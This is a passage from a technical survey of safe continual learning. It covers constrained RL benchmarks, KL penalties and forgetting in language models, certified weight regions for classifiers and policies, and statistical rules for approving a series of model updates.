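A policy that has learned to satisfy a safety constraint in one environment may violate it in the next, even if the definition of safety stays the same. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested eight algorithms on this problem in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. Two of their three benchmarks use simulated running robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", that must stay below a speed limit. Every million time steps, the robot loses limbs or gets them back. In the third benchmark, a robotic arm must close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the series, without tipping over a coffee mug.

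The table shows averages over all tasks and five training runs. Forgetting is the fraction of the agent's gain in reward (or, for the arm, in success rate) that was lost between leaving a task and returning to it. PPO is a widely used algorithm that limits each step by capping the benefit from changing an action's probability. CPPO-PID is a Lagrangian method with a more responsive multiplier.

| Algorithm | Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Cost |
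|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

The researchers' own method, Safe EWC, combines elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, with a reward of r − 5C, where C is the cost. It did well on both running robots. On the ant, it got almost the same reward as CPO, with a cost of 312 compared with CPO's 886.

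No method was both safe and useful on the arm. PPO-Lagrangian and Safe EWC forgot little, but they had learned little. The arm's costs also varied widely, with PPO's standard deviation more than twice its average, so five runs can't establish a reliable ranking.

CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned later in the series, although the rule about the mug never changed. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes. Safe EWC's violations did not spike, but its arm seldom completed its task, so it may also have had fewer chances to knock over the mug.

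A second new method, CF-EWC, gives less protection to weights associated with high-cost behaviour, so that the agent can unlearn it. Its costs were about as high as those of ordinary PPO with EWC. Reducing the protection does not by itself train the agent to avoid that behaviour.

The researchers also tried putting Safe EWC's penalty in the training loss instead of the reward. The penalty probably had no effect there, because the reported results are identical to those of PPO with EWC. A recorded cost doesn't depend on the current weights, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged. The researchers suggest instead that the penalty was too weak.

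### Anticipating a change

LILAC+, from Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tightens the constraints before conditions get worse. It builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020), whose algorithm gives the policy an estimate of how the environment is changing but sets no safety limits. In a simulated car joining a motorway, LILAC+ works as follows:

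1. Describe current conditions by traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise, and forecast how they will change.
2. Adjust the required gaps and closing speeds to the forecast.
3. Divide the speed of the expected change by the fastest change from which the system has recently recovered. If this ratio ρ exceeds 1, tighten the limits further.
4. Divide the remaining safety budget B among the N steps left, and allow less per step when the forecast risk R or ρ is high:

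τ = (B / N) × 1 / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1)).

5. Replace any action that breaks one of these limits with an acceptable one, much as a shield would.

With a budget of 10 and 50 steps left, each step can normally use up to 0.2. If the terms for risk and speed add up to 1, this limit drops to 0.1.

In the hardest test, the average number of violations was 165.1 without constraints, 4.8 with fixed constraints and 1.6 with LILAC+. The corresponding rewards were 177.6, 119.5 and 109.7. Most of the reduction in violations came from having constraints. Adapting them removed two thirds of the remaining violations but reduced the reward by about 8%. The system read the current conditions directly from the simulator, so this experiment doesn't test how well it would recognise them on a real road. Its guarantee also requires at least one acceptable action to exist, and there may be none when a gap is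 closing fast.

### Adapting a real robot

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) updated policies on an industrial robot arm after deployment. They first trained the arm in simulation to reach four targets, varying the noise and joint settings widely, and measured how important each weight was. They then made ten updates on the real arm for each target in turn, using ten episodes per update.

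The training algorithm follows the reward gradient when cost is well below the limit and the cost gradient when cost is well above it. Near the limit, it combines the two gradients. If they conflict, it first removes the part of each that opposes the other. The full method, SCDA, adds an EWC penalty based on parameter importance measured in simulation.

The researchers compared SCDA with leaving the policy unchanged and with versions that lacked the safety objective, the EWC penalty or both. Without the safety objective, the arm earned slightly more reward but learned to move too fast, overshot its targets and hit its joint limits. Further training did not correct this. With the safety objective but no EWC, the policy adapted quickly to the current target but got worse at the others. SCDA adapted more slowly but was the only version that improved combined reward and cost over all four targets.

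On a harder task, grasping a box, SCDA raised the success rate on the real robot from 20% to 60% and eliminated collisions. These percentages come from only five training runs, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The pattern in the reaching task is more informative because it shows that the robot needed both the safety objective and the protection against forgetting, which solved different problems.

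### The KL penalty in language models

For language models, the usual limit compares the policy with a fixed reference model, normally the one from which training began. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and the best possible policy for this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the best policy answers correctly 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. In both cases the relative probabilities of different correct answers stay the same as in the reference model.

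With a fixed reference, the penalty prevents gradual drift better than a trust region does, because it is the same whether the model reaches a given point in one large step or a hundred small ones. This protection weakens if the developer adopts each new release as the next reference. The penalty is also measured only on the prompts used in training. If a model trains only on maths, the penalty won't increase when its answers about weapons change, unless its answers about maths change too.

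### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Reinforcement learning seems to preserve earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with both methods and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. As performance on the new task improved, the models trained by reinforcement learning scored almost the same on tests of earlier abilities, such as general knowledge and coding, while the supervised models got substantially worse, especially after maths training.

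To find out why, the researchers built a small image classifier that had to label each even digit with any even number and each odd digit with any odd number, so many different sets of answers were equally correct. The KL divergence between the original and updated models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

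Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just produced. Suppose a classifier is shown an even digit, and any even answer counts as correct. It answers "4" with probability 0.3, "2" with 0.1 and "7" with 0.6. Keeping only its correct answers gives "4" 75% of the time and "2" 25%, a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original. A supervised dataset that always gives "2" is just as correct, but training on it gives a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. They also prove that a whole training run finds the closest policy, but only if the set of policies is convex, which is generally not true of neural networks.

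Two further experiments support the explanation. For the digit task, the researchers calculated the closest correct labels and used them for supervised training. The model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. On the science task, an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning, so learning from mistakes was not the main reason for the difference.

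Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests. They also found an alternative that uses supervised training and takes less compute. Generating new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, but generating them all once from the original model did not reduce it enough.

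KL divergence has predicted forgetting less reliably in later tests. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on another. Each correlation used only six models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than supervised training did, but learned the new task more slowly.

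### Does the advantage extend to safety?

Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test refusals or jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among the tasks they checked for forgetting, but their main results average the safety scores with scores for maths and other abilities, so stable scores elsewhere could hide a loss of safety.

The most direct evidence in favour comes from *CFA* (2026). After reinforcement learning on school maths, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 98.3% of harmful prompts, the same share as before. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on safety routing, supervised training on harmless examples removed most of a larger Qwen model's refusals. The two studies used different data and test prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable. *CFA* also found severe forgetting after reinforcement learning in models that process images, so its result for text may not extend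 to other kinds of model.

Staying close to the original model seems to help with safety. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness after fine-tuning both fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew, though they fell less in larger models. The advantage may also apply when safety is the new task, since *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning gave reasoning models a better balance of safety and reasoning ability than supervised safety training.

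None of this protects safety behaviour that the reward itself discourages. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a model that handles requests for repeat prescriptions. Supervised training first taught it a safety procedure that involved asking the patient more questions. Two forms of reinforcement learning then trained it further, with these scores:

| Stage | All cases | High-risk cases |
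|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.386 | 0.151 |
| After supervised training | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| After standard reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 0.032 |
| After reinforcement learning that credits individual turns | 0.415 | 0.043 |

Reinforcement learning improved the overall score by making the model ask fewer questions, which helped in the many cases where they weren't needed. But in high-risk cases, it left the model worse than before any training. A limit on average KL could allow such a change if high-risk cases are rare. A developer could instead set a separate limit on failures in those cases, as CPO does with its constraints, so that faster service for most patients can't offset missed dangers in a few.

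## Regions of weights that are proved safe

A developer can prove, before knowing what the next update will be, that every setting of the weights within some region meets the safety specification. The developer can then train the model with any algorithm on any data without a new proof, as long as the weights stay inside the region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed this approach in December 2025. It would suit products such as medical devices, where regulators can approve planned changes in advance. So far, however, the proofs cover only small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

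### Safe mechanisms and invariant domains

Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly a model with weights θ handles an input x whose correct answer is y. It could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An update mechanism M is any procedure that takes the current weights and a new dataset D′ and produces a change to the weights. It is δ-safe if

average of φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y) ≤ δ for every possible dataset D′,

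where the average covers the kinds of input that the developer wants to protect. "Every possible dataset" includes one that an attacker has poisoned. It also includes an empty one, so the model must meet the limit before any update. A mechanism that never changes an acceptable model is δ-safe too, so the definition doesn't ensure that the model learns anything.

A locally invariant domain is a connected set of weight settings that contains the current weights and whose members all meet the limit. If an update would move the weights outside this set, the developer projects it onto the set, replacing the update with the nearest one that keeps the weights inside. Any training algorithm followed by this projection is δ-safe. Enlarging the set never makes the best model in it worse at the new task, so the developer looks for the largest set that they can prove safe.

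### Passing a box of weights through a network

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Interval bound propagation calculates how far the network's outputs can vary when the weights vary within the box. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) had already used this method to check boxes of weights.

Take a network with one input, x = 2, one hidden unit and two output scores, "safe" and "unsafe". The network chooses the higher score. The weight into the hidden unit is w = 1, and the weights from there to the two scores are a = 1 and b = 0.5. Let each weight vary by 0.1 in either direction:

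1. The hidden value h = 2w lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves both limits unchanged.
2. The safe score ah is at least 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62.
3. The unsafe score bh is at most 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32.

The lowest safe score exceeds the highest unsafe score, so every network in the box chooses "safe" for this input. For a whole dataset, the developer counts the examples that pass this test. If 960 out of 1,000 pass, every network in the box is at least 96% accurate on the 1,000 examples. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

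The bounds can be too pessimistic. If the weights vary by 0.15, the lowest safe score is 1.445 and the highest unsafe score is 1.495, so the proof fails. Yet every network in this box still chooses "safe", because a is always greater than b and both multiply the same h. The calculation uses the lowest h for the safe score and the highest h for the unsafe score, but no single network can have both. The proof works for variations of up to about 0.14, although the network is safe up to 0.25.

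These losses grow from layer to layer. The calculation also picks the worst weights separately for each example, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Both simplifications make the certified box smaller than necessary, but neither causes it to include an unsafe network.

### Enlarging the box

To find a large box, the developer adjusts the limits α on all the weights to increase

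L(α, λ) = size of the box + λ(δ − certified error),

where the certified error comes from interval bound propagation. This primal-dual optimisation alternates between two steps, much like the Lagrangian methods for training policies:

1. Raise the multiplier λ if the certified error is above δ, and lower it, but never below zero, if the error is under δ.
2. Move the limits in the direction that increases L. This widens the box when λ is small and narrows it around sensitive weights when λ is large.

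The paper prints both steps with the opposite sign, which would shrink the box. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it has no useful gradient, and the search uses the probability of the correct answer instead. The search may also end slightly over the limit, so the developer recomputes the certificate for the finished box using accuracy itself.

The largest box isn't always the most useful. In the small network above, raising a can't cause a mistake on the protected input, so the search could keep raising a's upper limit forever without widening the range allowed for w. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice. Their boxes were still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the ones that allowed the best learning on the next task had appeared early. They therefore save boxes at intervals and use whichever works best for the next update.

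A sample of the next task's data helps much more. In one experiment, a network that had learned two handwritten digits had to learn two more and tell all four apart. With an ordinary box, its accuracy on the new digits was 20%. The best result without data from the new task was 39%, achieved by freezing the 5% of weights most important to the old digits. Using some of the new data to identify the weights that mattered least for the new digits, and freezing 82.5% of all the weights on that basis, raised accuracy to 73%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 15 to 25 points. Using the new data this way doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof has to succeed however the developer chose the box.

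Enforcing the box is simple. After each training step, the developer clips every weight to its limits:

θᵢ ← min(upper limit, max(lower limit, θᵢ)).

If a weight is allowed to vary between 0.9 and 1.1 and training moves it to 1.3, clipping sets it to 1.1. Clipping happens after the optimiser's step, so it still works with optimisers that rescale gradients, which can undermine gradient projection. But the guarantee holds only if whoever trains the model applies the clipping, and a user who has the weights can leave it out.

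### Several tasks and a shrinking box

After several updates, the weights must lie in the intersection of the regions for all earlier tasks. For boxes, this means taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each weight. If one task allows a weight to vary from 0.2 to 1.0 and another allows 0.6 to 1.4, the range from 0.6 to 1.0 remains.

An intersection can only stay the same or shrink as tasks are added. If each new task left 80% of a weight's remaining range, 20 tasks would leave about 1% of the original. The model would still satisfy every old requirement but could hardly learn anything new. A developer who keeps examples from the old tasks can avoid this by computing a new box around the updated weights for all the tasks together. The new box can extend beyond the old intersection.

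An earlier method, InterContiNet, used nested boxes from the start. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) trained a network within the previous task's box, then shrank the box until the network was certain to classify enough training examples correctly. On pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. Requiring the box to preserve 95% of that accuracy guaranteed that the network would stay at or above 90.5% on the task throughout later training.

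InterContiNet could still learn after 20 image tasks, but its guarantee reduced its accuracy. On five tasks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it averaged 72.6% accuracy when the network was given the task's identity. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) averaged 67.3%, and Learning without Forgetting, which preserves outputs instead of weights and offers no guarantee, averaged 93.0%. In a later comparison by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse. InterContiNet starts with a large box that may be unsafe and shrinks it, while their search starts from the trained weights and expands the box.

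### What a finite sample can prove

δ-safety concerns the average over all inputs of a certain kind, but a developer can test only a sample. If φ lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary margin. With confidence 1 − β, the true average exceeds the average over N independent examples by at most

√(ln(1/β) / 2N).

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(2.996 / 20,000) = 0.012, or about 1.2 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 5%, the developer needs a certified error of at most 3.8% on the sample. The margin is 3.9 points for 1,000 examples and 8.7 points for 200. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues draw 200 examples per task from their store of old data when they recompute a box.

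One sample can be enough to bound the performance of every network in the box. Once the box is fixed, each example has a single worst-case score across those networks, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of these scores. Every network in the box does at least as well as the worst case on every input, so later updates that stay in the box need no further statistical margin.

This reasoning fails if the developer used the same sample to shape the box. The search widens the box wherever the examples in that sample allow, and because it sets separate limits for thousands of weights, it can fit chance features of the sample. The certified error will then tend to be lower on the sample than on new data, and Hoeffding's margin doesn't account for that difference.

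Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data in their theory, but their algorithm for a series of tasks computes each region from that task's training data. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that InterContiNet's guarantees apply to its training set. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a better method, which computes the region from the training data and then bounds the error using separate test inputs.

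A developer could follow this arrangement by shaping the box with half of the data and certifying it with the rest. Testing several boxes on the same held-out sample requires a larger margin, because one of them might pass by luck. Dividing β by the number of boxes gives the larger margin. In the language experiments described below, the researchers saved a box every 20 iterations for up to 700 iterations, or up to 35 boxes. Testing all 35 on 10,000 held-out examples would raise the margin from 1.2 to 1.8 points.

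Even a valid certificate only limits the average error on the kind of input that was sampled. It doesn't cover jailbreaks unlike anything in the sample, and if it permits 5% error, all the errors could fall on one type of request. A developer can certify each type of request separately and intersect the resulting regions, but then each type needs enough examples of its own.

### Images and hate speech

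Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested their method on handwritten digits, in five tasks of two digits each. They certified all of a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. When the network was given the pair of digits that each image belonged to, all the methods worked well. Without that information, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, and the certified method was competitive with EWC and Learning without Forgetting. Storing 15,000 old examples greatly improved the certified method.

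For CIFAR-10, they froze a larger image network after the first task and certified only the classifier on top of it. When the classifier had to separate animals from vehicles in each new task, the certified method was more accurate than the alternatives. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than its measured accuracy, as expected of a worst-case bound. Telling all ten classes apart remained extremely hard for every method.

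The method took 43 seconds for two digit tasks, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. Computing the region took only 13 of the 27 extra seconds over ordinary training, although the paper attributes most of the extra time to this step. The other 14 seconds presumably came from training inside the region.

The language experiments used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. The researchers froze five embedding models and trained a linear layer on each one's output to detect hate speech in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. They then certified a region of weights for each layer and updated the layer on five other collections, including tweets and hateful messages with emoji. The certificates guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, and accuracy on the new collections was either as good as with EWC or slightly worse.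 A similar experiment extended an English sentiment classifier to other languages.

The comparison with EWC on hate speech isn't entirely fair, because all five certified classifiers are compared with EWC on a single embedding model, M2-BERT. A better embedding model could score higher regardless of the update method. The finite-sample margin is also larger here than the simple formula gives, because the researchers certified the average of two accuracies, one on hateful comments and one on other comments. If only 1,000 out of 10,000 comments were hateful, the margin for accuracy on the hateful comments alone would be 3.9 points.

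The proof covers one linear layer, and everything before it must stay frozen. It could still be useful for a guardrail, which classifies requests and may need frequent updates. But it doesn't certify a language model that writes text, so it gives no assurance about a chatbot's own refusals.

### Forbidden actions in reinforcement learning

A policy is harder to certify than a classifier, because changing the policy changes which states it reaches. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, avoid this problem by certifying the policy's choice in every state where a mistake is possible, whether or not the policy normally goes there. Their method, SafeAdapt, has four steps:

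1. Label an action in a given state as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state.
2. List the critical states, meaning those with at least one unsafe action.
3. Find a box of weights in which the policy's most probable action is safe in every critical state.
4. Train on the new task with PPO and clip the weights to the box after every step.

A program can generate the list from a rule such as "never move towards a neighbouring hole", so the developer doesn't need a full description of how the environment behaves.

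The search for the box needs a measure that changes smoothly, so SafeAdapt uses the total probability S of the safe actions. In a state with m safe actions, the most probable action is certain to be safe if

S > m/(1 + m).

The safe actions have an average probability of S/m, which is more than 1/(1 + m), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + m). The unsafe actions together have a probability of 1 − S, which is less than 1/(1 + m), so each unsafe action has a probability below 1/(1 + m). The most probable action must therefore be safe.

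The threshold is 1/2 with one safe action, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. A lower threshold can fail. With two safe actions at 0.33 each and an unsafe one at 0.34, S is 0.66, just under 2/3, and the policy chooses the unsafe action. SafeAdapt applies the threshold for the largest m to all states, which is stricter than necessary in states with fewer safe actions.

A policy can also be safe without passing the test. If the only safe action has a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each, the policy chooses the safe action because it is the most probable, but S is well below 1/2. Multiplying the policy's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 makes the probabilities more extreme without changing their order. A factor of five raises the safe action's probability to 0.51, which is enough to pass. SafeAdapt's test includes a setting for this scaling.

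### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. The holes or apples move between the old task and the new one. The table shows averages over ten runs after training on the new task.

| Environment and measure | Plain PPO | EWC | SafeAdapt |
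|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4: safe choices in the old task's critical states | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Old task: safe episodes | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Old task: reward | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| New task: reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5: safe choices in the old task's critical states | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Old task: safe episodes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Old task: reward | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
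| New task: reward | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt preserved safety without reducing performance on the new task. The result for plain PPO also shows why an average over states can be misleading. Its score of 0.88 is consistent with one wrong choice among eight critical states, yet the agent fell into a hole in nine runs out of ten, presumably because the state where it chose wrongly lay on its route.

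The guarantee covers safety on the old task but not performance. In one of the ten Frozen Lake runs, the SafeAdapt agent avoided the old holes but no longer reached the old goal. In Poisoned Apple, its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 before the update to 0.91, the same as with plain PPO. The agents trained with all three methods avoided the old poisoned apples in practice, so the certificate protected only against mistakes in states that the agents didn't reach.

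On larger Frozen Lake grids with a different layout, plain PPO chose safely in only about half of the critical states. EWC scored 0.74 on a 6×6 grid and 0.79 on an 8×8 grid, while SafeAdapt stayed at 1.00 on both. SafeAdapt's reward on the new task fell to 0.88 on the 8×8 grid, where the other methods still scored 1.00. The paper reports ten runs, but its figures for that grid fit eight runs better, since seven out of eight rounds to 0.88.

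### Conditions on the guarantee

SafeAdapt's proof requires a finite list of states, correct labels and at least one safe action in every critical state. The original policy must also be safe in all critical states, including those it never visits. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, so Anisimov and colleagues first trained the policy directly on the safe actions.

The deployed agent must always take its most probable action. If it sampled its actions instead, a policy that barely passed the test could take an unsafe action almost half the time in a state with one safe action. This requirement rules out most chatbots, which sample their words.

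The guarantee also applies only to the old task. An agent can fall into the new task's holes during and after training. To protect the new task from later updates, the developer would have to label its unsafe actions, make the policy safe there too and intersect the two tasks' safe regions. The experiments stop after one update, so they don't show how much room the weights would have to change after several.

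*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, ICML 2026) presents a related method, CertAlign, which keeps the weights in a region where every policy provably retains its behaviour on the old task. In tests on Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, CertAlign was the only method that preserved the old behaviour both provably and in practice, and it could still learn something new.

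Lunar Lander is an important step because its positions and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can list every state. A certificate based on sampled states would miss the states in between unless the proof also covered small changes in the input. As with distillation, an update that preserves the original model's behaviour also preserves its mistakes.

If the environment changes, a safety proof about the old one may no longer apply. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with verification-preserving model updates. Here "model" means a set of equations that describe how the environment behaves, such as how a car moves. Each update changes the equations, the control program and the safety proof together, so that the new controller is proved safe under the new equations.

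The agent starts with several such models and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. When its observations contradict a model, it discards that model. For example, a car might brake early enough for an icy road until its measurements rule out ice. Unlike SafeAdapt, this method protects against a changing environment, but engineers have to write the equations for each model, and at least one model must be accurate.

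### Reaching larger models

Interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may be practically frozen, because even a small range there spreads through all the later layers. Language models add another difficulty because they apply the same weights to every token. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out, in a study of hardware faults, that changing a stored weight affects every computation that uses it. Simple interval bounds ignore this and let the same weight take different values in different computations.

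Other shapes, such as zonotopes, can represent such links. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared error terms. In the small network above, with weights varying by 0.15, the hidden value is h = 2 + 0.3e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Both scores contain the same e, which partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The safe score exceeds the unsafe one by at least 0.16, so the proof succeeds, whereas it failed with interval bounds.

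*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes to bound the effect of rounding a network's weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' framework also allows zonotopes, but the algorithm they describe in detail uses boxes. The method in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) expands each box after verifying it and checks again, which covers more safe weights than using boxes of a fixed size.

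Random changes to a large language model's weights do little harm. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed each weight of Qwen2.5-7B at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01. They concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the model's safety score on AdvBench unchanged. But a small change in the worst direction destroyed all the abilities they measured. They also showed that averaging a model's behaviour over random noise limits the damage that fine-tuning can do in any direction.

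That limit is probably too weak to be useful at present. When noise with standard deviation σ is added to each weight, the standard bound guarantees that a safety score of 99% stays above 90% after an update of total length σ, which is 0.01 here. A single step of Adam, a common optimiser, changes most weights by about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 7 billion weights, the update has a length of about 0.84, which is 84 times too long. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many noisy copies of the model, not to the model itself.

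A direct limit on the unsafe rate faces a similar problem. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the condition

change in unsafe rate ≤ L × length of the update,

where L is the fastest rate at which the unsafe rate can change as the weights move. The paper doesn't estimate L, which may be very large, and warns that the result isn't a safety certificate. If the model always picks its most probable word, a tiny change in the weights can switch that word and alter the whole answer, so no finite L may exist.

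Some researchers have tried to find the weights responsible for safety so that developers could protect only those. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) compared four methods and found that the weights they selected depended heavily on the dataset, with overlaps that did not converge. Freezing one selection therefore doesn't dependably protect safety. A certified box limits every weight, so developers don't need to find the ones responsible for safety, but nobody has yet computed a useful box for a large language model.

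Certificates for adapters cover models closer to the size used in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) bounds the gap between a low-rank adapter's error on its training data and its error on new data of the same kind, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The bound grows roughly with √(q/N), where q is the number of adapter weights and N is the number of training examples, so the size of the underlying model matters much less.

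This bound doesn't define a region in which every adapter is safe, and low error on a new task isn't evidence about refusals. Applying the bound to safety data would take a great many examples. A rank-16 adapter on two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 in each of 32 layers has 8.4 million weights. Ignoring constants, the bound becomes informative only when the number of examples, N, exceeds the number of weights. Developers can reach that many by counting every token as an example, but whether a reply is harmful depends on the whole text.

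## Testing and releasing a long series of updates

A developer can test every update, release only those that pass, and still end up with an unsafe model. One reason is the gradual loss described earlier. If each update is allowed to score one point lower on safety than the previous version, ten updates can lower the score by ten points, even if every test measures the loss perfectly.

Tests also sometimes pass harmful updates. Suppose each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, and a developer tests 20 of them. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the tests share a blind spot, the results are not independent. The chance that at least one passes may then be lower, but if one does, others probably will too.

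Screening the training data doesn't remove the need for these tests, because data that looks harmless can still produce an unsafe update.

### Comparing each update with earlier versions

Gradual loss is an old problem in drug trials, where a new drug can pass if it is at most slightly worse than the last one. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses patients. A manufacturer proposes a series of new versions, and an automatic rule approves or rejects each one based on its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if neither falls by more than five percentage points and at least one improves.

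In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the version before it, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty updates would lower both by 12.5. A rule that compared each proposal only with the last approved version consistently allowed this decline.

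Comparing every update with the original version prevents this kind of decline, but it is not enough once the software has improved. If accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, a rule that allows a one-point drop from the original would let it fall to 89%. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. Comparing them only with the original worked about as badly as approving everything.

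Feng and colleagues therefore designed a stricter rule:

1. Test each candidate only on patient data collected after the manufacturer proposed it.
2. Compare it with every version approved so far, from the oldest to the newest, and stop at the first failure.
3. Approve it only if it is acceptable compared with all of them.
4. Give each candidate's tests an error allowance, and keep the total at or below 0.2 within a moving window of 15 rounds.

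This rule controlled bio-creep in both simulations. It sacrificed some performance in the second, where comparing candidates only with the last approved version gave the best average results because those tests were less strict. The rule's guarantee limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 per window, so about two could still occur over 150 rounds. An unlimited window would give a stronger guarantee, but the allowance would gradually run out, leaving later updates almost no chance of approval. Another version of the rule gives a manufacturer more allowance for proving that an update is better than earlier versions.

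These guarantees assume that the patients stay similar over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees can fail when the patient population changes. Chatbot developers have the same problem, since their users and the attacks on their models change constantly.

### One error budget for the whole series

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for neural networks. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and give the whole series of changes a single error budget δ. If δ is 0.05, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, however many changes the system tries. The procedure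 is:

1. Propose several changes and screen them on development data.
2. Choose one candidate and freeze it, along with the current version, the score and the test rule.
3. Reserve part of the budget before seeing any test results. The k-th test gets α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)].
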